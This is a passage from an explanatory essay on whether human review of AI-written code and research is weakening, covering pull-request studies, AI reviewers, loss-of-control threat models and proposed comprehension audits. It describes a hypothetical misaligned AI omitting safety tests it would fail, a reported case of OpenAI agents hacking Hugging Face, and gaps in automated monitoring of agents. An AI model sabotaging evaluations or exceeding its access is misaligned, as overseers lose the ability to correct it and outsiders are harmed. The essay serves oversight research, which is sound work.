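The most detailed evidence on checking comes from outside the laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

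The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer produced about 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90 per cent of them. Some of the increase had other causes that affected the whole company, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

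The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers rose by only half. The table shows the change for every 100 pull requests the company handled before the target. The numbers are approximate because they combine the study's percentages with the growth in volume.

| Human review | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
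| Someone reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Someone approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nobody reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewers read many of these, and the share of changes they read rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Code quality did not visibly decline. Developers merged nearly as large a share of their changes as before, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. After submitting an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This may mean that the AI's work was sound and needed less human review.

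A steady rate of undone changes could also mean that reviewers missed more faults and nobody has found them yet. Suppose that 2 per cent of changes once contained a serious fault, and developers found and undid half of those within a month, or 1 per cent of all changes. If 4 per cent now contain a serious fault but developers find only a quarter of those in the same time, they still undo 1 per cent. The merge rate is even less informative, because it stays high if reviewers approve changes too easily.

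He and his co-authors take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The two readings could also both be true, since the AI may be writing good code while people lose the ability to notice bad code. To find out, the company could have an independent expert examine 200 changes that reviewers approved without comment, and plant faults in some others.

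The study does offer the clearest example so far of something like the loop's fourth claim. When checking became a burden, the company delegated the checking too instead of delegating less work, and towards the end it began to approve some changes automatically. But reviewers fell behind because they had twice as much to review, not because they had become less skilled, though the study didn't test their skill.

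Anthropic similarly says that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a test on old changes, the reviewer found about a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on the company's website. That is useful, because good engineers had missed all of them. But the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds, and because it is based on Claude, it may miss the same kinds of mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

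### Fewer reviews, but not more careless ones

Studies of open-source software seem to disagree about how carefully people review AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues found that, in projects from 224 organisations, human comments per thousand lines fell between early 2024 and June 2026 by 64 per cent on changes that showed signs of AI use and by 54 per cent on the rest. Many of the rest probably also involved AI, since developers don't always disclose it.

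Fewer comments per line might only mean that changes have become longer. If a change doubles in length and its reviewer makes the same three comments, the rate halves. The share of changes that someone reviewed is stronger evidence that review has declined. It stayed at about 80 per cent where there was no sign of AI, but fell below 30 per cent for accounts that submit hundreds of changes every few months using automated tools. The lower figure depends on which projects are included, and was about 40 per cent in those that stayed active throughout.

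Other researchers found that AI-written code gets more attention from reviewers. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than changes written by people, although people merged the agents' changes faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review. However, it also cites a finding that many AI-written changes get no review, and *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most changes written jointly by humans and AI without an explicit review.

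These findings fit together if people often skip reviewing AI-written code but are careful when they do review it. The company that doubled its output had the same pattern. When He and his co-authors compared changes by the same author in the same month, those written by AI drew about 9 per cent more human comments. This suggests that the immediate problem in software is a shortage of attention. Skill could become a problem later, because developers who seldom write code or examine it closely get little practice at either.

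### What experts can still catch

Research is harder to check than code because a program that runs correctly can still answer the wrong question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

This is encouraging for human oversight, because the authors could judge the work without having done the agents' engineering. But they had recently worked on the same questions, so they were about as well prepared as a checker can be. Two cases are too few to show how often experts catch such problems, nor do they show whether the same people would have caught them after two years of delegating their research. The study supports keeping some researchers in practice rather than relying on whoever is available.

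An Anthropic experiment shows why a good score can't replace that judgement. Claude-based agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured success as the share of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the stronger model's potential that a method closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time. But the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and someone still had to judge whether a high score reflected real progress.

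Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement by asking it what to do next at points in real past projects. In 129 cases where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, the best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. A researcher who always followed Claude would therefore avoid some mistakes but abandon many good ideas, so she needs enough judgement of her own to know which suggestions to accept. The exact percentages are uncertain because another copy of Claude judged which suggestions were better.

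### How weaker checking could lead to loss of control

Poor checking at a software company leads to bugs. Some researchers think, for different reasons, that poor checking of advanced AI could lead people to gradually lose control over what AI systems do.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning is better at achieving what people can measure than what they want. A city might ask an AI system to reduce crime and judge it by the number of reported crimes. The system could lower that number by preventing crime or by making people less likely to report it. At first, people would notice when it did the latter and improve the measure. As AI systems took on more complex work, Christiano argued, this would become too hard for people to do by their own reasoning, and society would increasingly pursue goals that only looked right.

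*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes the risk of enfeeblement, in which people delegate more and more important tasks to machines, lose the ability to govern themselves, and become dependent on the machines.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, spending and cooperation. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI replaces much of what people contribute, that reason weakens, and people's influence declines even if no AI system tries to seize power.

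These arguments can be combined into one sequence:

1. Developers train and choose AI systems according to results that people can check.
2. Some systems find ways to do well on the checks without doing what people want.
3. People notice some of these problems and improve the checks.
4. As the systems take over more of the work, fewer people can notice the problems that remain.
5. Companies and governments come to depend on the systems, so it becomes costly to stop using them.

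The loop concerns the fourth step. In Christiano's account, people fall behind because the work outgrows their abilities, which could happen even if nobody forgot anything. With the loop, people's abilities may also shrink, so they could become unable to supervise systems they once could have supervised. The loop also connects the fourth step to the fifth, because people who can no longer do the work can't easily take it back.

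Suppose a laboratory has an AI system write the tests used to decide whether its next model is safe to release. The system is misaligned, meaning it has aims its developers didn't intend, and it tends to leave out tests that a model with similar aims would fail. Every test it writes is correct, but an engineer who had spent years designing such tests might notice what was missing. Her successors, who have only ever approved AI-written tests, feel uneasy but can't say why. The managers keep the system because it saves the work of 20 people and nobody can show that anything is wrong with it.

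The example is invented, and nobody has documented a case like it. It also assumes that managers require proof before they act, which isn't always true. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI put extra restrictions on a new model, Astra, because of preliminary evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The company had decided in advance that such abilities would require stronger security. A laboratory could similarly decide in advance to stop using a system if staff missed too many planted errors, even if they had found nothing wrong with the system itself.

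Capabilities are also easier to test than aims. An evaluator can ask a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds, but has no equally direct way to find out what the model would leave out of a safety test if it believed nobody would notice.

### Would firms notice bad work?

One objection is that firms have a strong financial reason to keep people who can find faults in an AI system's work. If the system writes poor code and the website crashes, customers leave and managers want to know what went wrong.

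This argument is persuasive for failures that happen quickly and harm the firm itself. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. When OpenAI discovered the breach, it shut down part of its training infrastructure, restored it with much tighter restrictions, and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence throughout training that its models behave as intended.

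But the objection is weaker for faults that take years to appear or mainly harm people outside the laboratory. A missing safety test does the laboratory no harm until something goes wrong, and even then others may bear most of the harm. Catalini and colleagues' argument for liability rules applies to such faults.

Caution also has immediate drawbacks for firms. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, it used 59 per cent less computing power for training experiments on models of that class, but increased use for other models made up about 85 per cent of the difference. The restriction probably made the work safer, but did little to reduce the amount of training.

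### Would rivals and outsiders notice?

A firm's rivals have an even stronger reason to find its mistakes. OpenAI can profit by exposing a flaw in Anthropic's model, and thousands of customers and independent researchers can look for flaws too.

Outsiders can test only the models they can use. Bodkin and colleagues note that laboratories use new models internally before releasing them, and that some of the most serious recent incidents involved unreleased models. Rivals are also delegating work to AI, and if they lose the same skills, competition won't bring those skills back.

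Outside evaluators have found weaknesses that a company's own staff let through. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, wording and framing. METR also criticised how the company presented its evidence. The review shows that outsiders can spot a poor argument, but they might still miss a fault in the thousands of lines of code or the experiments behind it.

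### Would new skills replace the old ones?

Programmers have given up skills before without disaster. Few can still read the machine code that computers run, because compilers produce it from languages that are easier to write. They learned to design larger programs instead. Supervising AI agents might be a similar change, requiring new skills such as writing clear instructions and deciding which results to examine.

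People do seem to learn some of these skills. In He and colleagues' study, developers' output was about 1.5 times its pre-AI level three months after they started using AI, and about twice its pre-AI level after nine months. Some of the increase came from better AI models, and the researchers couldn't separate that effect from learning.

Getting more work out of an agent isn't the same as finding its mistakes. He and his co-authors cite research which found that it still takes experienced developers to evaluate and debug what AI produces, and that access to AI widens their advantage. If so, directing agents well depends on knowing how to program, at least for now. A compiler is also much easier to trust than an agent. It follows fixed rules and is tested on millions of programs every day, so a programmer rarely needs to check its work. An AI agent may handle the same request differently each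 time and can misunderstand what the programmer wanted.

The objection would be much stronger if people who had never written much code could find planted errors in an agent's work as well as people who had. This would be fairly easy to test. Until someone tests it, a laboratory that lets its engineers' old skills lapse is taking the risk that the new ones won't be enough.

### What evaluators inside a laboratory could check

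Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring evaluators from several outside organisations into the company and give them access similar to its employees'. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Evaluators with that access could look at code, experiments and internal models that rivals never see.

They could also find out whether the staff understand their own work. Neither company has promised to let them do this, but Bodkin and colleagues have proposed a way, which they call a comprehension audit. It would work like this:

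1. The evaluators choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study it in detail.
2. They call a meeting with the people responsible, at short notice so that nobody has time to catch up.
3. They ask how the work functions, why the team made its main decisions, how it can fail and what the results mean. The team can use AI to find and display the work but not to answer.
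4. The team passes if, for each important question, at least one person can answer well.
5. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until someone understands it.

The audits don't require anyone to explain an AI model's internal workings, because nobody can yet do that fully. The evaluators would avoid blaming individuals, since people who fear punishment are more likely to hide what they don't know.

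Auditing a random sample of projects can reveal a widespread problem but may miss a rare one. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one project in 20 would fail, 17 audits would have a 58 per cent chance, and reaching 99 per cent would take 90. Evaluators would therefore also need to audit some projects that look risky, such as those where agents have produced a lot of code that nobody has commented on.

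The audits have the same weakness as the British nuclear inspectors' questions, so evaluators could also plant errors. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which a laboratory instructs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether its safeguards catch the sabotage. The proposal seems aimed mainly at automated safeguards, but evaluators could use it to test people too.

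The evaluators could examine Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents in the same way. According to Mint, one of the company's automated systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review. People see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Suppose the evaluators read 300 of the rest, chosen at random, and found nothing serious. They could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the unseen records were serious, but that could still mean nearly 1,000 serious cases a week. If they instead planted 30 serious cases and only 18 reached a person, they would know much more about how well the system works.

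Outside evaluators can't replace a laboratory's own expertise. They might discover that nobody understands a piece of training code, but they wouldn't be there to fix it every time it broke. Someone at the laboratory also has to know enough to act on what the evaluators find.

Good evaluators are scarce. Bodkin and colleagues think evaluators need to know as much as specialists in the work they audit, and relatively few people outside the laboratories do. Many evaluation organisations depend on the laboratories for access, which could make them reluctant to report bad news. Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading laboratory, so it isn't clear how often a team would fail or whether two groups of evaluators would agree.

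The evaluators can lose practice as well. For the first year or two, someone who leaves a laboratory to audit others may know exactly what to ask, but the methods she learned will soon be out of date. Von Braun dealt with this problem at Marshall by making his staff build some hardware themselves. An evaluation organisation could do the same by having its people train small models without AI help, or by sending them to work in laboratories for a few months at a time, as long as they didn't later audit projects they had worked on.
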